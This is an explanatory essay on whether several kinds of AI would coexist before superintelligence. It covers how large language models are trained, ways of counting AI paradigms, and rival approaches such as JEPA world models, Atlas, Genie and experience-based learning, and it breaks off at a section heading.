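# The order of AI milestones and whether several kinds of AI would coexist before one becomes superhuman

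## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is AI far above human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, and forecasts often assume that the first example will be a larger or better-trained version of today's large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. That assumption may be right, but it presupposes an answer to whether the first AI to surpass people across the board will be the only serious kind of AI or one of several. Few forecasts address that question openly.

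Suppose a company announces that its newest system outperforms human specialists in medicine, engineering, law and scientific research. Its rivals might be running similar systems, trained in much the same way on much the same data. Or they might be running quite different ones, such as a system that learned from video how objects behave and plans by simulating what happens next, or one that runs on chips that imitate neurons. Some of these different systems might already do certain jobs better than the new leader does. To judge which situation is more likely, we need to know what the present kind of AI is, and that is easiest to see from how developers make it.

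### How developers make a large language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that first learns to predict text and other data, and then learns through further training to follow instructions, reason and act. It is a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Commercial laboratories disclose little about how they set those numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long but covers the training data and process in about half a page. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi disclosed much more. It released six models with their data, code and training logs, and documented them in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest, with about 375 billion parameters, is the example here.

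The team began with a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers. Layer by layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers using those of the tokens before it, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". Finally, the network gives each token in its vocabulary (about 250,000 in the K2 flagship) a probability of coming next.

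At first the parameters are random and the probabilities worthless. Pretraining improves them. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, looks up which token really came next, and nudges the parameters in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The quantity it reduces is the average, over all positions in the text, of

−log *p*(next token | the tokens before it).

A network that gave the true token a probability of one half gets a penalty of 0.69 at that position, and one that gave it a probability of one in a hundred gets 4.6. The K2 team ran this procedure over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Software wrote much of this data, since the team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for the family of models. Predicting the last line of a proof or the answer to a chemistry question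 is hard without something that works like knowledge of mathematics or chemistry, and according to *K2-Horizon* this stage gives the model most of its knowledge. A shorter stage, mid-training, keeps the same objective and adds about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. It also increases how much text the model can take in at once, from 32,000 tokens to 512,000 by the end, and introduces records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

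After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. The main remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT based its reward on human judgements of the model's answers, and ChatGPT brought the result to the general public in November 2022, as *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) recounts. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers don't need human judges. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers in other fields, explains this method, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

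The K2 team applied reinforcement learning to five separate copies of its flagship model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which includes declining to answer when it should). Each copy acted in an environment such as an isolated computer, a search engine or a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and the training program updated the parameters to favour what had worked. The team then merged the five copies into one model in a few minutes, and finally trained it to imitate demonstrations of tasks it still handled badly. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding rather than for matching existing text, as pretraining does, so the model can in principle find methods that nobody wrote down.

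The relative importance of the training stages has been changing. Pretraining still used most of the compute (the processing that training consumes) in the K2 project. Yet *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, reports that over the past year the later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to later training and to extra computing when a model is used, and less to larger models. Whether such a large change in method already produces a new kind of AI depends on the test one applies.

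Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, but developers can still get more out of the model. One way is to give it time to reason. Before answering, the model generates a long run of intermediate steps, which the surrounding software hides or displays separately. OpenAI's o1 showed in late 2024 that longer reasoning, with training to support it, raised performance in mathematics and coding. Some later models let the user set the level of reasoning effort.

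Developers also give the model tools. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a web search, a piece of code or a click. An ordinary program carries out the command and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Early tool-using models learned by imitating demonstrations of searches and code runs. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how newer ones then learn by trial and error which tool to use and when, with rewards based on the outcome. A model working in this loop is an agent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page reports that the model can pursue loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand, each handling part of the job.

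### Terms

A paradigm is a way of making machines competent, defined by what the system learns from and how it learns. Systems from different developers can therefore belong to the same paradigm. By this definition, the sequence above, from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning and tools, is one paradigm, though people draw the boundaries differently.

An architecture is the design of the network or program that does the computing, and one paradigm can use several. The K2 flagship, for instance, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 192 alternative blocks, and a router sends each token through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. Each token therefore uses about 23 billion of the model's 375 billion parameters. The team's 32-billion-parameter model has no router and uses the whole network for every token. The two models differ in architecture but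 learn in the same way from much the same kind of data.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is the much higher level described at the start of this section. Some authors set the threshold higher still. Genewein and colleagues, for example, reserve the word for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, whether that takes weeks or decades. In a multipolar situation, several actors or AI systems hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest.

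American official documents now use one of these words differently, so a federal document about "super intelligence" may concern an ordinary chatbot. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term covers whatever American law already defined as AI, although the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

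### Kinds of AI and holders of power

The number of paradigms in serious contention when the first system becomes superhuman is easy to confuse with the number of actors (companies or states) that hold systems of comparable power. Either number can be large while the other is small.

| | One powerful actor | Many powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| **One paradigm** | One company's language model pulls so far ahead that no rival can catch up. | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and others compete with language models that they make in nearly the same way. This is roughly the position in late 2026. |
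| **Many paradigms** | One company or state leads with several unlike systems: a language model, a robot controller that learned from video, a scientific system that learned from experiments. | One firm leads with a language model, a second with an agent that plans inside a simulation it has learned, and a third with brain-like hardware, and none can dictate to the others. |

The two cells in the left-hand column describe possible futures, though the lower one has a small-scale precedent. Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go partly by playing millions of games against itself, and AlphaFold, which learned to predict protein shapes by training on shapes biologists had already measured. It also makes the Gemini language models. Genewein and colleagues count AlphaGo and AlphaFold as superhuman, each in a single domain. One organisation has therefore had several different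 kinds of AI system at once, though only Gemini is meant to have general ability.

Readers most often overlook the upper right cell, where many firms build nearly the same system, because a long list of competitors looks like variety. In July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, all within 24 days according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*. These companies compete hard, but their products are all language models.

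The likeness can extend to design details. For three of its smaller models, the K2 team took the number of layers, their width and the arrangement of attention from Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's mixture-of-experts layers follow a design by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a much smaller open model trained on AMD chips, notes that mixture-of-experts designs now appear across the leading open systems from Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Instella-MoE also went through the usual training stages, from pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens to reinforcement learning. New developers of this sort increase the number of actors without introducing a new paradigm.

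Copies of a model don't add to the number of paradigms or the number of actors. A thousand subagents running on one company's language model are still one paradigm controlled by one actor. A position in the table also doesn't determine the speed of takeoff, since many firms with similar models could advance together over ten years or ten months.

### What depends on the answer

The question matters most directly for forecasting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. The highest score rose from about 145 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to about 159 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro a year later. Both are language models. Extending this trend is a reasonable way to estimate when the first superhuman system will arrive, provided that system is also a language model. Otherwise, the trend shows the progress of a competing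 paradigm.

The inputs to such forecasts raise the same difficulty. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper computing, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then round down. Cheaper chips and larger budgets would help many kinds of AI, but a more efficient way to train transformers might not help a system that learns by other means very much. The group considers four routes from AGI to superintelligence, but only continued scaling has a past record that forecasters can use to fit a model. The group considers the effects of a true paradigm shift nearly impossible to predict.

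Safety researchers face a similar uncertainty. Much of their current work is on language models and uses the fact that these models work in words. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic interviewed it about its circumstances, audited its behaviour in conversation and examined its internal workings. Reasoning models also produce intermediate steps that a person can read. An agent that plans by simulating a room in long lists of numbers might leave nothing a person could read, and researchers would have to find out which of their methods still worked on it.

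The answer also affects whom rules must reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developers who could do it are few and easy to find. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already apply to such developers, and Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for both. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility of a new paradigm that needs far less data or energy. Such a paradigm could give comparable power to organisations that no regulator is watching. Even with a single paradigm, it may be hard to bring all the developers together. Stanciuc reported that when President Trump published pages from his renaming order, they showed his signature alongside those of leading figures at Google, Anthropic,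 Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nobody signed for Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which build the same kind of system.

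## What counts as a separate AI paradigm

A customer choosing between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 would count two AI systems, while a forecaster might count one kind of AI. Both are right because they count at different levels. People who debate the future of AI use at least five levels, often without saying which one they mean.

### Five levels

The broadest level is the route, the general way something more intelligent than people might arise. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the five routes he lists. One is software, which is what most people mean by AI. Another is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in great detail, turning the scans into a model of its neurons and connections, and running the model on a powerful computer. The other three are biological enhancement of human brains,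 for instance through repeated genetic selection of embryos; interfaces that connect brains to computers; and networks or organisations that become far more capable than their members.

Bostrom thought some of the five were more promising than others. According to *SRG 4*, the guide's next instalment, he considered brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because of the health risks and partly because our senses already move information in and out of the brain very well. He expected emulation and biological enhancement to succeed eventually through steady progress in existing technologies. Other experts disagreed about emulation. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, emulation got 46% among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence and 0% among the most-cited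 authors in AI.

Bostrom's list changed with the level of detail. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article he wrote for The Conversation around the time of the book, also has five entries, but three of them are kinds of software: programs that borrow principles from the brain, programs that people derive from mathematics, and programs that rely on brute computing power. The other two are emulation and human enhancement, and the list omits brain-computer interfaces. Today's language models don't fit neatly into one of these software categories, since they use networks loosely inspired by the brain and also need enormous computing power.

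Within software, the next level is the learning paradigm, which is what a system learns from and how. Architecture is the level below that. Genewein and colleagues point to Mamba and S4, two network designs that could replace the transformer's attention mechanism. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the computation, while with Mamba or S4 it only doubles. A Mamba network trained to predict the same text as a transformer would be a language model with a different architecture.

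A model family is one developer's line of related models, such as Claude or Gemini. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) counts at roughly this level, tracing separate pathways for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Microsoft. These distinctions are useful for studying the industry because the companies made different commercial and technical choices, but all five pathways are based on language models.

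The finest level is how people combine models in use. The same model can answer a question alone, work with a search engine, or act as one of a thousand agents on a project. Fletcher and Khan argue that the useful question is which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues consider whether a large group of agents could become superintelligent when no single member is. Such a group would be a new combination and would resemble Bostrom's organisational route, though every agent in it might be a copy of the same language model.

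### Two meanings of "paradigm"

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made the word "paradigm" famous with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses in which he used it. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community is committed to, including its theories, instruments, techniques and values. In the narrow sense, it is a particular achievement that other scientists take as a model, such as Maxwell's mathematical treatment of the electromagnetic field. In periods of "normal science", researchers solve puzzles within the paradigm and tend to explain away results that don't fit. If enough of these results accumulate, the community may lose confidence in the paradigm and adopt a different one. Kuhn called this a revolution, and he thought it differed in kind from unusually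 fast progress.

Kuhn's account of paradigms is hard to apply to coexisting kinds of AI. He regarded competing schools with different methods as a sign that a science was immature and had no paradigm yet, so a field with four paradigms at once would be odd in his terms. He also argued that theories from different paradigms have no common measure, but AI systems that learn in very different ways can play the same game or take the same test, and anyone can compare their scores.

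The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted the idea of a paradigm to industry in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected technological problems, using selected scientific principles and material technologies (definition reproduced in *Technological Regimes*). The internal combustion engine and the semiconductor are examples. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) adds that engineers within a paradigm share ideas about how to improve things, and usually a basic model of the product that they refine over time.

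In *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, Dosi and Nelson (2009) show that a change of technological paradigm changes which problems engineers focus on. Engineers who made electronic components from valves worried about heat loss and the quality of the vacuum. With solid-state components, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation much more. Dosi and Nelson reserve "radical innovation" for advances linked to a change of paradigm and call all other progress "normal", however large or fast it is. By this standard, a sudden leap in a language model's test scores is not evidence of a new paradigm.

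Products can also differ greatly within one paradigm. Dosi and Nelson observe that two drugs for the same disease may have less in common than a 1937 Volkswagen Beetle and a Ferrari from 2000. Drug companies still share a paradigm because they draw on the same kinds of knowledge and search for new molecules in similar ways.

Most of the AI debate uses something close to Dosi's sense. Genewein and colleagues, for example, describe the current paradigm by giving the steps for making a language model, from pretraining to tool use. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, is closer to Kuhn. He treats paradigms as frameworks of basic assumptions and methods, and his main examples from AI's history are symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules; classical statistical learning, which favours models that mathematicians can analyse; and deep learning, which trains large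 neural networks. That division is helpful for a history of the field, but it places ChatGPT and AlphaGo in the same paradigm.

Economists also have trouble deciding how broadly to define a paradigm. Dosi and Nelson distinguish their narrow sense from Carlota Perez's broader "techno-economic paradigm", which can cover all of information technology. In Perez's sense, all of AI might be part of a single paradigm.

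### Evolutions, shifts and common ancestors

Genewein and colleagues make a finer distinction between evolutions of the current paradigm and true paradigm shifts. They call a change an evolution if a very large research community is already working on it with the most capable models. Examples include much longer memory, learning that continues after release, and training for decisions in interactive environments. They think some of these will be necessary for human-level AI. A true shift would be more dramatic, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. The candidates they mention include networks that communicate in brief spikes, as neurons do, and reinforcement learning that replaces ordinary pretraining.

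This distinction suits the group's purpose of working out what forecasters can anticipate, because research that thousands of people are doing in public is easier to follow than an idea nobody has had yet. It works less well for counting kinds of AI, because it depends partly on how popular an idea is. If every leading laboratory began working on spiking networks, that research would start to fit the description of an evolution, even though the networks would be no more like transformers than before. The group already places world models in both categories, listing explicit ones among possible shifts and discussing robust internal ones as part of the current paradigm's evolution.

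Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests asking how recently two systems shared an ancestor. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the landmarks behind today's models as a family tree:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers, in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer and the large language model in 2017
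- chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022
- extended reasoning in 2024

The latest landmark from which two systems both descend shows how closely they are related. All of today's chatbots share a recent one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning without being a language model, so it would branch off between 2010 and 2017. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which would make it a more distant relative of today's chatbots. People who say AGI needs a "new paradigm" can therefore mean breaks of very different sizes, and Alexander argues that even a large one might come soon.

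The test is better than a yes-or-no answer, but a family tree only shows lineages splitting. Engineers also combine lineages, and a system descended from two of them has no obvious place on the tree. Alexander's 2017 entry is also a problem because it groups an architecture (the transformer) with a kind of model that happens to use it.

### Four hard cases

Genewein and colleagues put models that reason at length before answering within the current paradigm, and on Alexander's tree these models separate from earlier chatbots only at the last branch. One could use Dosi and Nelson's example of valves to argue that they are a separate paradigm. Solid-state components made engineers care about miniaturisation, and extended reasoning similarly gave developers something new to improve, namely how much a model gains from extra time.

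Reasoning models currently belong to the same learning paradigm as earlier language models because they still depend on learning from text. They learn first from text and then, through reinforcement learning, from their own attempts at problems. Without the first stage, a network with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof by chance, so reinforcement learning would have little to reward. If a developer found a way to train reasoning models without text, they would no longer belong to the same paradigm.

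AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself without human examples, starting from the rules alone. It is a deep neural network, so Nguyen's scheme groups it with ChatGPT, and Alexander's test dates their last common ancestor to 2010. It is a separate paradigm if systems are classified by what they learn from. The distinction between evolutions and shifts doesn't clearly classify AlphaZero, because it covers possible changes to the language-model recipe, and AlphaZero is an older system that developed alongside that recipe.

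A world model that runs on a transformer is harder to classify. Suppose a team trains a transformer on video from robots, and the commands each robot received, to predict the next camera image. It has the same architecture as a language model, and predicting the next image is much like predicting the next word. But it learns from recorded events and actions, which makes it a different learning paradigm. On Alexander's tree, it descends from only the transformer half of the 2017 entry.

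A language model might also develop an internal picture of how objects behave as a by-product of predicting text, but it would still be a language model. This helps to explain why world models can fall on either side of Genewein and colleagues' line. Researchers disagree about which networks contain a world model, and Nguyen notes a continuing debate about those that play board games or generate video.

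The last case pairs a language model with a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from formal rules. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many in the language of a proof checker called Lean. This pairing combines deep learning with the explicit rules of symbolic AI, and it looks rather like what Marcus predicted. The checker does not descend from any landmark on Alexander's tree, but Genewein and colleagues would consider it a tool, and they count tool use as part of the current paradigm.

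Lean doesn't learn. If it only filters a language model's finished proofs, the pairing is a new way of using the model. If developers use Lean's results as rewards during training, the language model learns through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is already part of how such models are usually trained. Either way, there is only one learning paradigm. A system that learned mathematics from the checker alone, with no human text, would be closer to AlphaZero.

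### A worked count

The effect of choosing a level is easiest to see with a fixed list of systems. A full list would be much longer, but this sample has fourteen entries that were available to developers or researchers by late 2026. Ten are established families of language models: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai's GLM, K2 and Instella. The other four are AlphaZero, AlphaFold, an experimental language model with the Mamba architecture, and Dreamer, an agent that learns a simulation of its surroundings and practises inside it.

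| Level | What the sample contains | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Software | 1 |
| Learning paradigm | Predicting text, usually followed by reinforcement learning; self-play; learning from measured proteins; learning a simulation from experience | 4 |
| Architecture | Transformers that use the whole network for each token; mixture-of-experts transformers; Mamba; the separate designs of AlphaZero, AlphaFold and Dreamer | 6 |
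| Model family | Eleven families of language models and three other systems | 14 |
| Combination in use | Ten language-model families in four arrangements each, plus the other four systems | 44 |

The last row assumes that each of the ten established language models can answer immediately, reason first, use tools, or run as a team of agents. That gives 40 combinations, and the four remaining systems bring the total to 44. Letting one model plan a task while a model from another family checks the work adds 90 pairs (ten planners, each with nine possible checkers), for a total of 134. At this level, the count mostly reflects how inventively people use the models.

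A category at a finer level can span more than one at a broader level. The K2 family, for example, spans two of the architectures in the table, and one of those architectures spans several families. Including one more ordinary language model in the sample would add one family and four combinations, but there would still be four learning paradigms.

### The most useful level

The learning paradigm is the best level for counting kinds of AI when asking whether several will coexist. Counting by route puts Claude and AlphaZero in the same group despite their differences, while counting by family or combination separates systems that learn in the same way. Architecture is a more serious alternative because a better design can make a system much cheaper or more capable, but a developer who replaced a transformer with Mamba could keep the training data, the objective and much of the later training.

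The data a system learns from also affects which obstacles it faces. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. That would greatly affect language models but barely affect a system that generates its own experience through self-play. They also raise the possibility of an "abstraction barrier," meaning that AI that learns from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. If such a barrier exists, changing the architecture might not remove it, but a system that learned directly from sensors might avoid it.

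This classification takes judgement when a system learns from several sources. A reasonable test is which source the system could not do without. When engineers connect several trained models, it is better to classify each model than the whole assembly. For example, a robot that uses a language model to choose its next task and a video-trained world model to predict the result of each movement contains two paradigms.

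## The approaches being developed in parallel

In late 2026, researchers are working on at least five ways of making machines competent that don't begin with predicting human text. Some train networks to predict abstract features of a scene, and others train networks to generate the scene itself. David Silver's company wants agents to learn everything by trial and error. François Chollet's company searches for programs, and a small community of neuroscientists hopes to copy a brain. (Networks of specialised agents are a separate matter, since they mostly combine models that already exist.)

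Each approach could become a rival to language models, a component that language-model developers absorb, or a tool for other jobs. A rival would have to reach general ability without a language model at its core. For several approaches, the role depends on whether one considers what a company hopes to build or what anyone has built so far.

People use the term "world model" for quite different machines, including both networks that predict features and networks that generate scenes. Fei-Fei Li, co-founder of the start-up World Labs, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Li means a model that learns the statistical structure of space and time, such as how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured, while Yann LeCun means one that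 lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

### Predicting features: JEPA

Suppose a camera films a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day. A network that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel has to place every leaf, which is impossible to do accurately and hardly matters for catching the ball. LeCun's solution is to predict a summary of the next frame. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network called the encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, its embedding. A second network, the predictor, estimates the next embedding from the current one and from any action the robot took. Training reduces

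‖*P*(*E*(current frame), action) − *E*(next frame)‖² + anti-collapse penalty,

where *E* is the encoder and *P* the predictor. The first term is the prediction error. On its own it has a useless solution, because an encoder that gave every frame the same numbers would make every prediction perfect. The penalty rules this out, for instance by pushing the embeddings to spread out evenly in all directions.

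To plan with the trained model, a robot encodes its camera image and a picture of the goal as embeddings. A search program uses the predictor to test many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal's embedding. The robot carries out the first action, then repeats the process with a new camera image.

For years, this worked better in theory than in practice. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* describes JEPAs as notoriously fragile to train. LeWorldModel, by LeCun, Lucas Maes and others, is a JEPA of about 15 million parameters that trains stably from raw pixels using an objective with only two terms. French Tech Journal reports that LeWorldModel plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained networks, because it doesn't have to generate images.

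The best recent robot result comes from *JEPA Dots* (2026), published in November. It describes a controller that learns how actions change a scene separately from the goal that a written instruction specifies. The controller succeeded 84.9% of the time, against 68.8% and 69.9% for two controllers built on V-JEPA 2.1, a general-purpose video model. Its success rate ranged from 64.8% to 95.8% across four groups of tasks, so it was still unreliable on the hardest group. The whole system has only about 39 million parameters. Although the controller comes from outside the language-model paradigm, roughly 23 million of those parameters belong to MiniLM, a small ready-made language network that processes the instructions.

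LeCun's company is also interested in text. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), Balestriero and LeCun trained a JEPA on pairs of texts that describe the same image, then measured how well its embeddings agreed with those of a vision network. For each item in a test set, they found the ten nearest neighbours according to each network and counted the overlap. Their 109-million-parameter model scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. On the same collection of texts, the JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the agreement that next-token prediction reached with 900 million.

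That is a striking gain in efficiency, but on a narrow measure. The score measures agreement with a vision network, not the ability to answer a question or plan a task, and 0.184 means that the two networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. The paper also proves that JEPAs trained on different kinds of data learn the same embedding, up to a rotation, if their training pairs relate the same states of the world. The proof assumes an idealised finite world and doesn't cover JEPAs whose predictors take actions into account, which are the kind robots need.

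The paper argues that next-token prediction is a poor kind of JEPA, in which each training pair consists of the beginning of a document and its continuation. If so, language-model developers could adopt better pairs without abandoning their models. *StepJEPA* (2026) already adds a JEPA objective to small language models, training them to predict an embedding for each step of a calculation. As model size rose from 19 million to 124 million parameters, accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems rose from 34.2% to 89.6%. On problems of ten operations, longer than any in the training data, it rose from 6.6% to 35.2%. These models are tiny, and nobody has shown that the benefit persists in models as large as Claude or Gemini.

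LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs in Paris. The company announced a $1.03 billion seed round in March 2026, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, a vice president at AMI Labs, told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. LeCun thinks language models cannot reach real intelligence. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

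LeCun's own models still have trouble when the world changes. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from his circle in May found current models brittle. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes one response, a model that corrects itself while planning if, for example, an object weighs less than expected. JEPA's backers are the most open about wanting to replace language models, but so far they have shown that it is a good component for robots and might improve language models.

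### Generating scenes: Atlas and Genie

World Labs, by contrast, builds models that generate pixels. Its newest model, Atlas, produces complete images of places from viewpoints that no camera has occupied. It learns from images and video by diffusion, a method in which a training program adds random noise to a picture and the network learns to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture emerges.

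World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes its system as a multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer. "Autoregressive" means that it produces one item at a time and bases each on those before it, as a language model does with tokens. A user supplies a sequence of text and images, and each image can include a camera position and a time. Atlas then generates a view by removing noise from a blank frame while attending to everything earlier in the sequence. It adds the finished view to the sequence and starts the next one. World Labs reports that the final model has 14 billion parameters and a native context of 128 views.

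Atlas can produce a minute of video along a camera path that the user designs, and it can usually reconstruct a real place from two or three photographs. World Labs reports that Atlas beats specialised 3D reconstruction models. Its performance also improves with more training compute, which is what made language models such a good investment.

Atlas has an architecture closely related to ChatGPT's, but it belongs to a different paradigm because it needs to learn from images and video. Neither its architecture nor its training data makes it a rival to ChatGPT. The version that World Labs released in November has tools for exploring a scene, changing its lighting and exporting it to games or to the graphics program Blender, but it does not choose goals or actions. World Labs also wants Atlas to help robots plan, and engineers can already use it to turn video of a real place into a simulation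 for robot training.

A robot would need to know which parts of a scene are real. Invented houses are fine in a film but dangerous for a delivery drone. World Labs describes an aerial view that Atlas made from a single photograph of a garden. The garden was right, but Atlas invented the rest. A second photograph fixed the cottage next door, and a third fixed the main house.

Google DeepMind's Genie generates scenes as a person moves through them. Bruce and colleagues trained the original version, described in *Genie* (2024), on video of platform games without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. One network compressed each frame into tokens, and another had to represent the change between frames as one of eight codes. A third predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and a code. The codes ended up working like the buttons on a controller, although nobody had labelled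 them.

Genie has since become much more capable. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a version in October with sound, better physics and natural human motion, in which Gemini steers the simulation. Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers in November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Language models can also explore such worlds. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced an agent that acts in 3D virtual worlds, using Gemini to reason about what to do.

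Google hasn't said how much it spends on Genie. In September, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* that the chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy World Labs, which had raised roughly $1 billion, for $8.2 billion in shares. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirmed in November that the deal had closed and that Li had become AMD's chief scientist. Generative world models are for now tools for film, games and simulation, but they could become very important as environments for training other systems.

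### Learning from experience alone

AlphaZero is still the best illustration of learning without human data. For each position in a game, its network produces a set of move probabilities, *p*, and an estimate of the final result, *v*. A search program uses both to explore possible continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program then plays the game to its end and records the true result, *z*, as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, training reduces

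(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*.

The network therefore gets better at predicting who will win and learns to suggest immediately the moves that the search took much longer to find. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training data. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games.

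David Silver led that work, and Richard Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI has learned most of what it can from human data. They expect future agents to learn from streams of experience that last for years, with rewards based on measured effects in the world. A health agent's reward might combine a person's resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

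Their essay allows agents to start with human data. One of its main examples, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning. Developers already train language models partly through learning from experience in this broad sense, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Silver's new company has a stricter aim. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin of its investor Sequoia, describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic movement to new science through its own actions, without pretraining or imitation. The British government's fund Sovereign AI (2026) is also a backer, and NVIDIA is working with the company to design computing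 infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning.

If the superlearner worked, it would be the purest rival to language models, because it would learn without human text. The difficulty is finding an environment where it can learn. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games. But a new medicine takes years to test, and a beginner choosing actions at random would almost never invent one. Someone would have to build the "world built to teach it" that Huang and Lin describe, and the agent would learn any errors in it.

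An agent can partly get around this by learning its own simulator. Hafner and colleagues showed in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (2025) that Dreamer could collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations. Dreamer learns to predict how compressed descriptions of its surroundings will change, then practises on the predictions. The result is impressive because a player needs a long series of tools to reach a diamond, but Minecraft is still a world written by programmers that runs quickly and with little computation. Ineffable's approach needs something similar for chemistry, engineering or ordinary life.

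### Searching for programs

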